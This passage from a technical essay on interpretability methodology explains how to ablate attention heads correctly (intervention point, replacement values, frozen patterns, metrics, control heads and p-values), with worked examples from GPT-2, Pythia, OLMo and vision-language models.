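Attention patterns can also rule out a claim. If a head gives "sat" a weight of 0.001 and the vector it reads there has length 4, that position contributes a vector of length only 0.004. Unless other vectors in the model are also tiny, the head isn't copying "sat" from that position to any meaningful extent. This test requires inputs on which the head is supposed to act, and a check of the vector's length as well as the weight. An earlier head could have moved information about "sat" to another position, so the head might still promote "sat" without attending to it. That behavior would need a different description, because induction as defined here requires attention to "sat" itself.

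The same reasoning limits what one can say about the heads in OLMo that later become first-position heads. At 2 billion training tokens, their selectivity of 0.6 means they gave the first position less attention than the average position. They already mattered to the model but were not yet acting as attention sinks.

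## Ablating a head correctly

Ablation tests the third claim about an induction head, that the model's prediction depends on it. The experimenter has to choose where in the attention layer to intervene, what to replace the head's output with, which later computations to let respond to the change, and what to measure. Each choice can change which heads seem to matter.

### Where to intervene

The formula hᵢ = W_O rᵢ gives each head its own output matrix. Most software combines these into one large matrix, the output projection, and multiplies it by the vectors rᵢ of all the heads in a layer, joined end to end. Each head has its own slice of the joined vector, but the projection mixes all the heads into every number of its output.

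Suppose a layer has two heads that each produce a single number, 2 for head one and 1 for head two. If the projection has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), the layer writes (2 + 1, 2 − 1) = (3, 1) to the residual stream.

| Intervention | Input to the projection | Output of the layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Remove head one | (0, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Zero the first output channel | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |

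Zeroing the first output channel ablates neither head one nor head two, because it removes only part of each head's contribution and leaves the rest in the second channel.

The mistake is easy to make in GPT-2 small because each attention layer outputs 768 numbers, and its 12 heads together also produce 768 (64 each). Code that zeroes "the slice for head 3" therefore runs without error whether it is applied before or after the projection. Huang found the mistake in an existing implementation and measured its consequences.

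Huang compared the two methods on the copying task described earlier, using common English words that are single tokens. Huang generated 200 examples and set half of them aside for later tests. On the other 100, Huang ablated each of the 144 heads with each method and recorded how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. The two sets of results had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Two random lists of five would not overlap 84 per cent of the time, so the wrong method did no better than guessing at picking out the top five heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again did not overlap.

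The two methods disagreed by 0.067 nats per head on average. This is about a sixth of the effect of the top five heads, 0.412 nats, though Huang describes the two effects as comparable. The disagreement is still more than twice the average effect of a randomly drawn head, so it would hide most real differences between heads.

The correct method is to zero the head's slice of the projection's input. Xu also does this. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) applies the method to models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share keys and values. Each head still has its own slice at the projection, so zeroing that slice ablates only that head, whereas changing a shared value vector would affect every head that uses it.

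A few automatic checks can catch mistakes. Before each experiment, Huang's code confirms that the intervention zeroes only the requested slice and that switching it off restores the original output exactly. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* removes heads cumulatively in several orders and checks that all the orders give the same result once every head is gone. This check would not catch an intervention on the wrong side of the projection, because zeroing every slice of the layer's output also gives the same result in any order.

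### What to put in place of the output

The simplest replacement is zero. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which studies the heads that emerge when developers train models to reason, shows what this removes by splitting a head's output into two parts:

h(x) = μ + δ(x),

where μ is the head's mean output over some reference set of inputs and δ(x) is the deviation on input x. Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation keeps μ and removes only the deviation.

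The difference matters because later layers may depend on the constant part. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) repeats Neel Nanda's argument that if a head always adds 100 to the residual stream, zeroing it could badly damage the model even though its output contains no information about the input. The paper studies a small transformer that continues number sequences with a fixed linear rule. Replacing the outputs of the first-layer heads with their means over 1,000 samples raised the mean squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, so these outputs barely depend on the input.

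Olsson and colleagues explain that a constant can matter because removing a head may shift the input to an MLP layer enough to "break" some of its neurons, even if the head had no meaningful role. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), which cuts models down to the parts they need for one task, found zero ablation too aggressive. The reduced models had to keep more components to perform well.

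*Thinking Sparks!* still uses zero ablation, partly because mean ablation often failed to distinguish between groups of heads. A larger difference alone doesn't justify preferring an intervention, since the extra effect may come from removing the heads' constant output. But the paper treats a large effect only as evidence that the model depends on the heads being present at all.

Mean ablation and zero ablation sometimes give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Mean ablation did about 90 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, both on GSM8K and on simple arithmetic. Such agreement is good evidence that the damage doesn't come from removing the heads' mean output.

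**Choosing the inputs for the mean.** An induction head's mean output over ordinary text can be very different from its mean over repeated random tokens, because the head is active on only one of them. The experimenter must also choose between one mean for all positions and a separate mean for each. Separate means preserve information about position but can also leak information about the text. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) points out that if one prompt is longer than all the others, the "mean" at its last position is just the head's output on that prompt, so the ablation removes nothing there. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, avoid this problem by averaging over 500 texts of exactly 3,000 tokens each and cutting the result to the length of the prompt.

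*Optimal ablation for interpretability* also does not ablate the start token's position under any method. The head's output there is the same for every input, so it contains no information to remove, and other heads may rely on that position when they find no match.

Resampling replaces the head's output with its output on a different, randomly chosen input. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) does this with little compute by shifting the outputs one place along a batch of 25 inputs, so that each input gets its neighbour's output. Because the head really produces these outputs, resampling avoids the unnatural values that zero ablation can create, but it also adds information about the wrong input.

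**Redirecting attention to the first token.** The experimenter can also force the head to put all its attention on the first token. If the head normally attends there when it finds no match, this switches the head off and produces an output that the rest of the model often receives. It is a poor choice if the head does not normally do this, or if the first token is a random word.

To compare these methods, suppose an induction head raises the logit of the token it attends to by 3. Whenever it finds a match, it also writes a signal of strength 1 that later layers can use to detect repetition. The correct next token is t in this sequence and w in another repeated sequence.

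| Replacement | Effect on the logit of t | Effect on the logit of w | Repetition signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3 | 0 | 1 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean over many repeated sequences | about 0 | about 0 | 1 |
| Output from the sequence where w is correct | 0 | +3 | 1 |
| Attention on the first token | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row assumes that the head writes nothing when it is inactive. Mean ablation keeps the repetition signal but spreads the copying over so many tokens that the copying almost disappears. Resampling reduces the logit of t relative to w by 6, twice as much as zero ablation does, because it replaces the right answer with a wrong one. If the other sequence had a different length, the resampled values might come from positions where the head had no match, and the repetition signal would disappear too.

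### A case where two replacements disagree

An experiment on GPT-2 small suggests that real induction heads write something like this repetition signal. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies "entropy neurons" in the last MLP layer, which change the model's confidence but have little effect on which token it ranks first. These neurons write in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. This increases the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalisation shrinks all the logits and brings the probabilities closer together.

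Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100 tokens of web text followed by an exact copy. One entropy neuron, number 2378 in layer 11, became much more active during the copy. They suspected that induction heads caused this, so they forced heads 5.1, 5.5 and 6.9, the three with the highest prefix-matching scores, to attend to the first token.

Redirecting head 5.1 reduced the neuron's average activation from about 9 to about 4. Redirecting either of the others alone made little difference, but redirecting all three brought the activation close to its level in the first copy. For comparison, the researchers redirected other heads in layers 5 and 6 that gave the first token more than 0.6 of their attention on average but had prefix-matching scores below 0.1, and this had little effect.

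Next, they replaced each induction head's output with its mean over the second copy, where induction was taking place. For head 5.1, this lowered the neuron's activation only from about 9 to about 8, about a fifth of the effect of redirecting the head's attention.

The two results are compatible because the interventions remove different things. Redirecting attention removes everything that head 5.1 writes when it finds a match, while mean ablation keeps the part of that output common to all repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that much of the neuron's activation comes from a general signal that induction has occurred, rather than from information about the particular token. With mean ablation alone, they might have concluded that head 5.1 barely influences the neuron, and redirecting attention alone would not have let them tell a general signal from a specific one.

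The result depends on which text the mean is taken over, because a mean over text without repetition would probably have removed the general signal too. The signal alone does not seem sufficient, since inserting the same means during the first copy hardly raised the neuron's activation. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that other heads must also detect the repetition and that later layers combine the two signals, but they did not test this.

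An induction head is worth testing with at least a mean ablation over repeated sequences and an ablation that redirects attention. If only redirecting attention has an effect, the model depends on the head's general response to repetition and not on the token it copies.

### What else to hold fixed

When an experimenter ablates a head, every later layer receives a different input. Later heads may attend to different positions, and this may account for much of the effect. Olsson and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of ablation:

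1. In a full ablation, they replace the head's output with zero and let everything after it change.
2. In a pattern-preserving ablation, they first run the model normally and record every attention pattern. They then run it again with the head's output set to zero and force all the heads to use the recorded patterns.

In the second case, the ablation can still change what later heads write but not where they attend. The two methods should therefore give very different results for the two heads in the induction circuit. In the cat sentence, the minimal circuit should behave like this:

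| Ablated head | Full ablation | Pattern-preserving ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | The induction head no longer finds "sat", so the prediction fails. | The induction head still attends to "sat", so the prediction survives. |
| Induction head | The prediction fails. | The prediction fails. |

A previous-token head can thus be essential for induction and still have no effect under pattern-preserving ablation. The main results of Olsson and colleagues use only the pattern-preserving method, which suits induction heads but probably understates the importance of heads that work by changing other heads' attention patterns. When the two methods give different results, the difference measures how much of a head's effect goes through later attention patterns. But *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) used both methods and got similar results.

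Freezing the attention patterns makes the effect of an ablation simple to calculate. In an attention-only model, each head then acts linearly, so ablating one is equivalent to subtracting every term that contains it from the logits, apart from the effect of normalisation. This does not hold in models with MLP layers, which respond nonlinearly to the missing output.

A stricter experiment holds all later components fixed, which leaves only the head's direct effect on the logits. Gould and colleagues compared the direct, indirect and total effects of the successor head in Pythia-1.4B on ordinary text. With mean ablation, succession accounted for 27 per cent of the head's total effect but only 6.5 per cent of its indirect effect, which passes through later components. With values from other inputs instead of means, succession accounted for 5.8 per cent of the indirect effect and 33 per cent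 of the direct effect. How specialised the head seems therefore depends on whether the experiment lets later components change.

### Blocking only the claimed attention links

Ablating the whole head also removes anything it does apart from induction. A more precise intervention blocks only the head's attention to the induction target. The experimenter sets the score sᵢⱼ to minus infinity for the query position i and target position j before the softmax, so the weight Aᵢⱼ becomes zero. If the claim is right, this should remove the head's contribution to the prediction. If it barely changes the prediction but ablating the whole head changes it a lot, the head's importance comes from something else.

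Crosbie and Shutova used this method on language models with 8 and 20 billion parameters, but their printed formula swaps the two positions. They want to stop a later position c from attending to an earlier position r, but the formula sets the entry for r attending to c to minus infinity. That entry is already minus infinity because no token can attend to a later one, so applying the formula as printed would change nothing.

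A head still writes an output when a link is blocked, because its attention weights must still sum to one. In an earlier example, the target had a score of 5, the start token 4 and seven other positions 0, so the target got 0.71 of the attention. Blocking the target raises the start token's share from 0.26 to 0.89, so the head mostly writes what it would write at rest. If the start token's score had also been 0, the head would instead spread its attention evenly over the eight remaining positions and write a mixture of unrelated tokens.

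This may explain why, in the larger model, InternLM2-20B, blocking the induction links lowered accuracy on few-shot tasks (in which the prompt contains worked examples) more than replacing the heads' entire output with a mean. Crosbie and Shutova take the larger drop as a sign that the heads depend on their particular attention pattern. With those links blocked, the heads may also have attended to the wrong tokens and passed misleading information to later layers, which a mean output would not do.

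The experimenter can avoid the problem by setting Aᵢⱼ to zero after the softmax and leaving the other weights unchanged. This subtracts only the term Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ from the head's output. It has the same drawback as zero ablation, since the total output may be smaller than what later layers received in training. Running both versions shows whether the redistributed attention matters.

When a sequence appears more than twice, the experimenter has to block every induction target, because a head that cannot attend to one will attend more to the others.

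### What to measure

Accuracy, the most obvious measure of an ablation's effect, can only show changes in which token the model ranks first. In the first of Huang's two tasks, adding two numbers between 1 and 20, GPT-2 small got none of 200 problems right. Because of this floor effect, no ablation could lower its accuracy, even if it removed a head that the model uses for numbers.

The model was right 99.5 per cent of the time on the copying task. A large loss from ablation would lower its accuracy, but a moderate one might not. The mean log-probability of the correct word was −0.83 nats, equivalent to a typical probability of 44 per cent. Ablating one of the top five heads lowers the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, which would reduce the typical probability to about 29 per cent. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a word with that probability can easily still rank first, so accuracy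 might not change.

Log-probability does not have this problem. On the addition task, its mean was −7.44 nats, and it could have moved in either direction.

But log-probability can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the claim. The log-probability of token t is

log p(t) = zₜ − log Σᵥ exp(zᵥ),

where zₜ is the logit of t and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It falls if the logit of t falls, as the claim about induction heads predicts, but it also falls if other logits rise. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* therefore records both terms separately, along with the two highest logits and a measure of how far the whole distribution has moved.

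Induction heads in GPT-2 small give a specific reason to do this. When Stolfo and colleagues held the entropy neuron down to its average level from the first copy of the repeated text, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by as much as 70 per cent, meaning the model became much more confident. Head 5.1 helps activate this neuron, so it lowers the model's confidence even if it also promotes the correct token. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the net change in log-probability could understate how much the head promotes the token.

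Measures that subtract one loss from another can be misleading too. Olsson and colleagues measured learning from context by how much lower a model's loss, or prediction error, is at the 500th token than at the 50th. To their surprise, ablating most heads other than induction heads increased this measure. Suppose an ablation that damages general prediction raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.3 at the 50th token and from 2.6 to 2.8 at the 500th. The model is worse at both positions, but its measured gain from context rises from 0.4 to 0.5. Olsson and colleagues suggest that some tokens can be predicted either from general knowledge or from context, so context helps more when general knowledge fails. Reporting both losses along with the difference shows whether the model got worse overall.

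### Induction tests with almost no room to fall

Floor effects are a serious problem for Xu's induction tests. The models have to predict B after a second A, and even before any ablation they rarely did so:

| Model | Correct before ablation (of 2,000) | Ablated induction heads | Correct after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 81 (4.05%) | 3 | 5 (0.25%) |
| OLMo 1B | 20 (1.00%) | 3 | 1 (0.05%) |
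| OLMoE 1B-7B | 96 (4.80%) | 4 | 0 (0.00%) |

These are relative falls of 94 to 100 per cent, and Xu concludes that the heads are causally necessary for induction. The heads probably do contribute, but the size of the fall is weak evidence of how much. In Pythia, B lost first place in at least 76 sequences. This does not show whether B's logit fell by 0.1 or by 10, or whether anything changed in the 1,919 sequences that the model already got wrong. If B was only narrowly ahead in the 81 sequences it got right, a small disturbance could have been enough to displace it.

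Ablations of randomly chosen heads show how unstable this measure is. When Xu removed nine random sets of 11 heads from Pythia, accuracy ranged from 0.65 to 36.05 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent for the intact model. Xu could not find a consistent explanation for why removing heads sometimes raised accuracy. But the rest of the model must already have been able to predict B in hundreds of sequences that the intact model got wrong, so a score of 4 per cent doesn't mean that the model can do induction on only 4 per cent of sequences.

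Accuracy also cannot rank groups of heads when ablating either group brings it close to zero. In Pythia, ablating eight previous-token heads reduced accuracy to zero, and ablating the three induction heads reduced it to 0.25 per cent. Accuracy would be about the same whether both groups are essential or one matters far more than the other.

Xu also recorded the target token's logit, a more useful measure here, but reports these results as accuracies. Another solution is to make the task easier. Xu's sequences contain only one matching token among 256, while Huang's copying task has three matching words in a row. An experimenter could vary the length of the match, or the number of copies, until the intact model gets perhaps half to three-quarters of the answers right, so that accuracy can either rise or fall.

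Ablation results are much clearer when the model's accuracy starts high enough to fall substantially, as in one of Xu's experiments. A 51-million-parameter model learned to repeat a codeword that had appeared earlier in a text, and got it right 84.3 per cent of the time. Ablating four heads in the first layer reduced this to 15.1 per cent, while ablating four others in the same layer left it almost unchanged at 84.7 per cent.

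## Choosing control heads and control tasks

Ablating five heads often lowers a model's performance, regardless of what those heads do. A drop in performance is therefore evidence about particular heads only if it is larger than the drop from ablating suitable control heads. The choice of control heads depends on which rival explanation the experimenter wants to rule out.

| Rival explanation | Control |
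|---|---|
| Removing any heads would do this. | Random heads from the whole model |
| Removing any heads in these layers would do this. | Random heads from the same layers, in the same numbers |
| Removing any heads that attend to this material would do this. | Heads in the same layers that give it a similar amount of attention |
| The heads only looked important by luck. | New examples that played no part in choosing the heads |
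| Removing these heads damages everything. | Another task, or prompts on which the heads should be inactive |

A head can pass one of these tests and fail another. Ablating first-layer heads may do much more damage than ablating random heads from the whole model, because every later layer depends on the first, but no more than ablating other heads in the same layer. Or it may do more damage than ablating those other heads, but harm every task equally.

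### Random heads and heads from the same layers

Huang used both kinds of control heads on the copying task in GPT-2 small. The five heads with the largest effects on one half of the examples were 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0. Huang measured their effects on the other half and compared their average with that of each of 1,000 random draws of five heads from all 144. A second set of 1,000 draws matched the five heads' layers, so each draw had three heads from layer 0, one from layer 1 and one from layer 11.

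| Heads | Mean fall in log-probability (nats) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Five selected heads | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 (95% confidence interval) |
| Random | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 (5th to 95th percentile) |
| Layer-matched | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 (5th to 95th percentile) |

None of the 2,000 draws matched the selected heads, so these results exclude the first two rivals comfortably.

The two controls also differ in whether they can include the selected heads. The random draws could, and about 16 per cent of them would contain at least one, which makes that control slightly harder to beat. The average over all 144 heads is about 0.029, so the five selected heads must account for roughly half of the total, and the other 139 average only about 0.015. The overlap would have been much greater in the layer-matched control, because three of the twelve heads in layer 0 are selected heads, so Huang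 excluded them from that control.

Huang had already measured every head's effect, so these controls required no further runs of the model. But each draw averages the effects of ablating five heads separately, not together. An experimenter who ablates the selected heads together must also ablate each control set together, because the joint effect often differs from the sum of the separate effects.

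### Selection by luck

Selecting heads because their measured effects are the largest exaggerates those effects. Suppose none of 144 heads had any effect, and the measurement noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 nats. The five heads with the largest measured effects would still average about 0.11 nats on the examples used to select them, and about zero on new examples.

Huang's selected heads kept their effect on the second half of the examples, and the effects of all 144 heads in the two halves had a rank correlation of 0.974, so the selection owed little to chance. However, Huang used only one split, and the same program generated both halves. Testing whether a head matters only for some quirk of the format, such as the full stop between the two copies of the words, requires changing the format, because new examples from the same program would have the same quirk.

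### From control draws to a p-value

If k of B control draws have an effect at least as large as that of the selected heads, the Monte Carlo p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1).

Adding the ones counts the selected set as one more draw, which it would be if it were no different from the controls. Without them, p would be 0 whenever no control matched the selected heads, and no finite number of draws can justify that value.

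The number of draws limits how small p can be. A study that tests several claims also has to correct for the chance that one of them succeeds by luck. The Holm correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on.

| Draws | Smallest possible p | Smallest p after correcting for 12 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.167 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.57 |
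| 250 | 0.004 | 0.048 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.012 |

Huang reports p = 0.001 for both comparisons, the smallest value possible with 1,000 draws. The p-value would be the same if the selected heads had only just beaten the best control, so a paper should also report the effect size. Five draws are too few to reach the usual threshold of 0.05, so it is better to report all five results than to calculate a p-value.

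Drawing more controls adds no information once every distinct control has been drawn. A head in GPT-2 small has only 11 others in its layer, so even if it ranks above all of them, p is 1/12, or about 0.083. For a claim about one head, the experimenter can report its rank within its layer and add controls from nearby layers.

### Why the lowest-scoring heads are an easy comparison

Some studies use the heads that seem least involved in the task as controls. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how Llama3-70B completes patterns such as ABA and ABB made of random tokens. They scored each head by moving its output from one prompt to another and measuring whether the answer changed as their account predicted. They then ablated more and more heads on a separate set of 20 prompts, starting with the highest-scoring.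 For the control, they ablated the lowest-scoring head in the same layer in place of each high-scoring head.

Ablating high-scoring heads quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. In the control, getting the same result required ablating almost every head in the model. This shows that the high-scoring heads matter far more than some other heads in the same layers, but not that they matter more than a typical head.

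Comparing the top-scoring head with only the lowest-scoring one can make an ordinary head look special. Suppose a layer has eight heads. Ablating any one of six of them raises the loss by 0.5 nats, and ablating either of the other two doesn't change it. If the top-scoring head is among the six and the lowest-scoring head is among the two, their effects differ by 0.5 nats. But ablating a head drawn at random from the other seven raises the loss by 0.36 nats on average, because five of those seven have the same effect as the top-scoring head.

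The lowest-ranked heads can also work against the behaviour, in which case using them as controls inflates the apparent effect of the top-ranked heads. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) measures how often a model relies on names in its input after the experimenters have swapped them. The rate was 73.6 per cent with ten random heads ablated and 82.5 per cent with the ten lowest-ranked heads ablated. Using the lowest-ranked heads as the baseline would have added about nine points to the apparent effect of the top-ranked ones.

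Yang and colleagues' control is still a reasonable test of whether their score ranks heads by importance. Random sets of heads from the same layers would also have tested whether the top heads stand out, and given a distribution to compare them with.

### How the choice of controls changes the conclusion

A study of vision-language models, which answer questions about images, shows the effect of these choices most clearly. Researchers often look for "visual heads" by measuring how much attention each head gives to the relevant part of an image. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, made 12 lists of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. Across the lists, they varied the type of question, the images, and whether they measured attention from the words of the question, the last token of the prompt or the model's answer.

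Each list of heads was tested in two ways. The masking test stopped the heads from attending to the image and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell, then subtracted the fall measured when the image did not show the answer. The steering test forced the heads to attend to one part of the image and measured how far the answer shifted to match that part.

In the steering test, the 12 lists scored between −0.30 and 0.17, while individual random sets of heads from the same layers scored between −0.34 and 0.84. Comparing a list with only one random set could therefore have made it look far better or far worse than chance. Kadir and Sonntag point out that two earlier studies of visual heads each used only one random set. When each list was compared with 20 random sets, none steered the model significantly better. For example, one list scored 0.148, and its random sets averaged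 0.147.

Changing the type or number of controls changed several other results:

| Lists and test | Control | p |
|---|---|---|
| Four lists from questions about position, steering | layer-matched, 20 draws | 0.24 to 0.43 |
| The same four lists, steering | matched on layer and attention, 20 draws | 0.048 |
| One list from answer tokens, masking | layer-matched, 20 draws | 0.095 |
| The same list, masking | matched on layer and attention, 20 draws | 0.048 |
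| Two lists from the words of descriptive questions, masking | layer-matched, 20 draws | 0.048 (0.57 after correction) |
| The same two lists, masking | layer-matched, 250 draws | 0.004 (0.048 after correction) |

For the attention-matched controls, the researchers replaced each head with one from the same layer and the same fifth of heads when ranked by attention to the image. These controls were easier to beat than the less closely matched ones for the first five lists in the table, although a closer match would be expected to be harder to beat. The attention-matched sets' average steering results varied widely, from −0.29 to 0.43, so these sets were not a stable baseline. None of the results for the five lists would be statistically significant after correction for 12 tests.

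The effect in the last two rows is much stronger. The two lists scored 0.116 and 0.126 in the masking test, which is 17.5 and 19.2 standard deviations above their random control sets, whose averages were within 0.002 of zero. With only 20 random draws, even an effect this large could not have passed the corrected threshold.

Another control tests the rival explanation that any set of heads attending to the image would give the same result. The 100 heads with the most attention to the image scored −0.002 in the masking test, although they shared 38 to 48 heads with each of the four lists based on the words of the question. High attention to the image therefore does not by itself make a set of heads necessary.

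For an induction head, the controls are heads in the same layers that attend to the same region of the text, such as duplicate-token heads, or heads that attend to the first token as often as the induction head does, as in Stolfo and colleagues' experiment.

It is worth matching control heads on the size of their output weights as well as on attention, because a head with large output weights can disturb later layers more than its neighbours whatever it computes. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) examines what heads in the language model Gemma 4 31B do when researchers reuse its frozen weights for other kinds of data. Ablating head 28 in layer 26 did 2.8 times as much damage as ablating controls with a similar level of activation, but only 1.2 times as much as ablating controls with similar output weights. The size of the weights may therefore explain most of the head's apparent importance. The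 evidence for this is limited, because none of the four measured properties, including output weight size, significantly predicted the damage across all 32 heads in the layer.

### When layer matching fails

Layer-matched controls are of little use in layers where removing almost anything badly damages the model, as in Xu's test of successor heads in OLMo 1B. Removing the selected heads can hardly do much more damage than removing the controls, even if the selected heads have a special role. Layer matching also fails when the selected set is so large that too few other heads remain in the same layers to serve as controls.

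*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) has examples of both problems. Wang used only the weights to group heads that seem able to pass information to each other, then ablated the group containing most of the model's induction heads. The test input was a sequence of 128 random tokens shown twice. The "induction gain" is the average loss on the first copy minus the average loss on the second, and the table gives the percentage of this gain that each ablation removed. The control figures are medians over five random sets of heads, each the same size as the group.

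| Model | Heads in the group | Group | Layer-matched control | Random heads outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 94.7 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 86.2 | 27.4 | 6.9 |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 108.5 | 20.3 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 101.3 | 97.1 | 63.5 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 97.1 | 90.5 | 2.9 |

The control results are clear in GPT-2 small. In Pythia-160m, layer-matched control heads do four times as much damage as random heads from outside the group, so part of the group's effect probably comes from the layers it occupies. The group still does far more damage than the layer-matched heads, which are the fairer baseline.

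The two controls seem to contradict each other in Pythia-2.8B. The group includes more than half of the heads in 17 layers, so those layers have too few other heads to form a separate control set with the same number per layer. Wang filled the gaps with heads from the group itself, which supplied 222 of the 443 control heads. This control's 90.5 per cent is therefore partly the effect of removing heads in the group. The other control uses only heads outside the group, so it doesn't match the number per layer. Removing 443 of those 581 heads barely affected copying, which is good evidence that most of what the model needs for copying is inside the group. But because the group has 443 heads, this result is almost no evidence about any one of them.

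In GPT-Neo-125M, ablating the layer-matched control heads destroys almost the entire gain, even though only 2 of the 32 overlap with the group. Ablating random heads from outside the group also destroys 63.5 per cent of it. Wang suggests that the model is fragile because a single dimension contains 43 per cent of the variance in its residual stream. In a separate experiment, deleting two random dimensions of the residual stream destroyed 60 to 98 per cent of the gain. Wang therefore reports the GPT-Neo result as a caveat rather than as evidence for the group.

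Five control sets can be too few, even when the set of heads being tested is moderately large. When Wang ablated 24 heads in GPT-2 small (the group without its induction heads and one previous-token head), the gain fell by 13.5 per cent. The 24 heads look important compared with the median of 5.6 per cent for five layer-matched sets, but ablating one of those five reduced the gain by 36.1 per cent. The p-value is therefore at least 2/6, or 0.33.

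*Thought Anchors* (2025) ran into the overlap problem while ablating heads with sharply peaked attention in a reasoning model. When 128 or 256 heads were selected, each layer had enough unselected heads for a random control. With 512, the selected heads made up most of some late layers, so the paper used the heads with the least peaked attention as controls there. If 60 per cent of a layer's heads are selected, the bottom 60 per cent must include a fifth of the layer's heads that are also selected, which is a third of the selected heads in that layer. The comparison then has two faults, since the overlap makes the control harder to beat and the use of low-scoring heads makes it easier.

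In layers that are sensitive to ablation, it is usually best to test fewer heads. Mean ablation can also help. If removing any small set of heads from a layer still destroys the behaviour, the evidence supports a claim about the layer but not about the selected heads.

### Is the damage specific to the task?

Control heads show whether the selected heads matter more than others, but not whether they matter for copying in particular. To test this, Huang also measured their effect on addition problems and subtracted it from their effect on copying:

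specificity = (fall in log-probability on copying) − (fall in log-probability on addition).

Huang then calculated the same difference for the 1,000 random sets. This matters because some tasks are more sensitive than others to losing heads, whichever ones are removed.

| Model and run | Specificity of selected heads (nats) | p |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 200 examples per task | 0.139 | 0.078 |
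| GPT-2 small, 500 examples per task | 0.056 | 0.274 |
| DistilGPT2, 200 examples per task | 0.492 | 0.001 |

In the first run, the heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word in the copying task by 0.412 nats, so they must have lowered that of the correct sum by about 0.273, or two-thirds as much. The random sets had an average specificity of 0.011, but 77 of the 1,000 were at least as specific as the selected heads. In the larger run, 273 were. Huang had decided in advance to do the larger run once and report it regardless, so its weaker result is hard to dismiss. On copying alone, the selected heads still had a larger effect than both kinds of control heads, with p = 0.001 each time.

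In DistilGPT2, the selected heads lowered the log-probability by 0.586 nats on copying but only about 0.094 on addition. The method can therefore detect specificity, so its failure to detect it in GPT-2 small is informative.

Addition was an imperfect control task, though, because GPT-2 small never got a sum right. A further fall in the probability of the correct answer may reflect a change in how the model handles numbers, or in how likely it is to produce any number after an equals sign, so it does not show that the model lost an ability to add. Huang tried no other control tasks. A better one would be a task that the model does about as well as copying but that requires no copying, such as completing common phrases.

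A similar problem affected Kadir and Sonntag's masking test. Their control question came with an image that did not show the answer, so the model already scored near chance, and damage could not lower its average score much further. To check for general damage, they masked five other sets: heads that attend mainly to the first token, heads that attend mainly to text, whole layers, and random sets of 200 and 400 heads. These sets scored between −0.001 and 0.025, compared with 0.125 for the selected heads.

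They also confirmed that intervening on these control sets could lower the model's performance. When they blocked the heads' attention to text instead, the probability of the right answer to a question that needed no image fell by 0.23 to 0.78 for every set except the one of heads that attend to the first token, out of five sets in total. This check matters because a control set that has no effect under any intervention would be as weak a comparison as the lowest-scoring heads.

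Predicting ordinary text is another useful control task. In GPT-2 small, Wang found that ablating the five strongest induction heads raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.09 nats, while ablating the whole group of 30 raised it by 0.51. In GPT-2 large, ablating the group raised the loss by 4.8 nats, which makes the correct next token about 120 times less likely on average, so the model lost far more than the ability to copy. A small rise is compatible with a specific role in induction, because ordinary text also contains repetition.

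### Necessity for copying does not identify the copier

Wang's list of induction heads allows a further check on Huang's result. The five heads in GPT-2 small with the most attention to the induction target were 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10. None of them is among the five heads that Huang selected:

| | Heads | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Largest effect on copying when ablated singly (Huang) | 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3, 11.0 | 0, 1 and 11 |
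| Most attention to the induction target (Wang) | 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2, 7.10 | 5 to 7 |

Wang's heads matter for copying. Replacing all five outputs with their means removed 60.8 per cent of the induction gain, while doing the same to the most damaging of five layer-matched control sets removed 1.4 per cent. Huang ablated one head at a time with zeros on short lists of English words, whereas Wang ablated the heads together on long random sequences. When several heads contribute to the same function, each can seem dispensable when ablated alone, which may be why none of Wang's heads are on Huang's list.

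Huang's heads in layer 0 come too early to search for predecessor marks, but they may help build the token representations that later heads compare. If so, removing them would stop induction even though they do none of the matching or copying.

Ablation on a copying task finds the heads that copying depends on, which can include earlier heads that the copying head relies on. Better controls would not have fixed this. Ablating Huang's heads hurt copying more than ablating random heads or heads from the same layers, and the effect held on new examples, but all of these results are compatible with a supporting role. To identify the head that does the copying, an experimenter also needs to measure where the head attends and what it writes.

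### Prompts on which the head should do nothing

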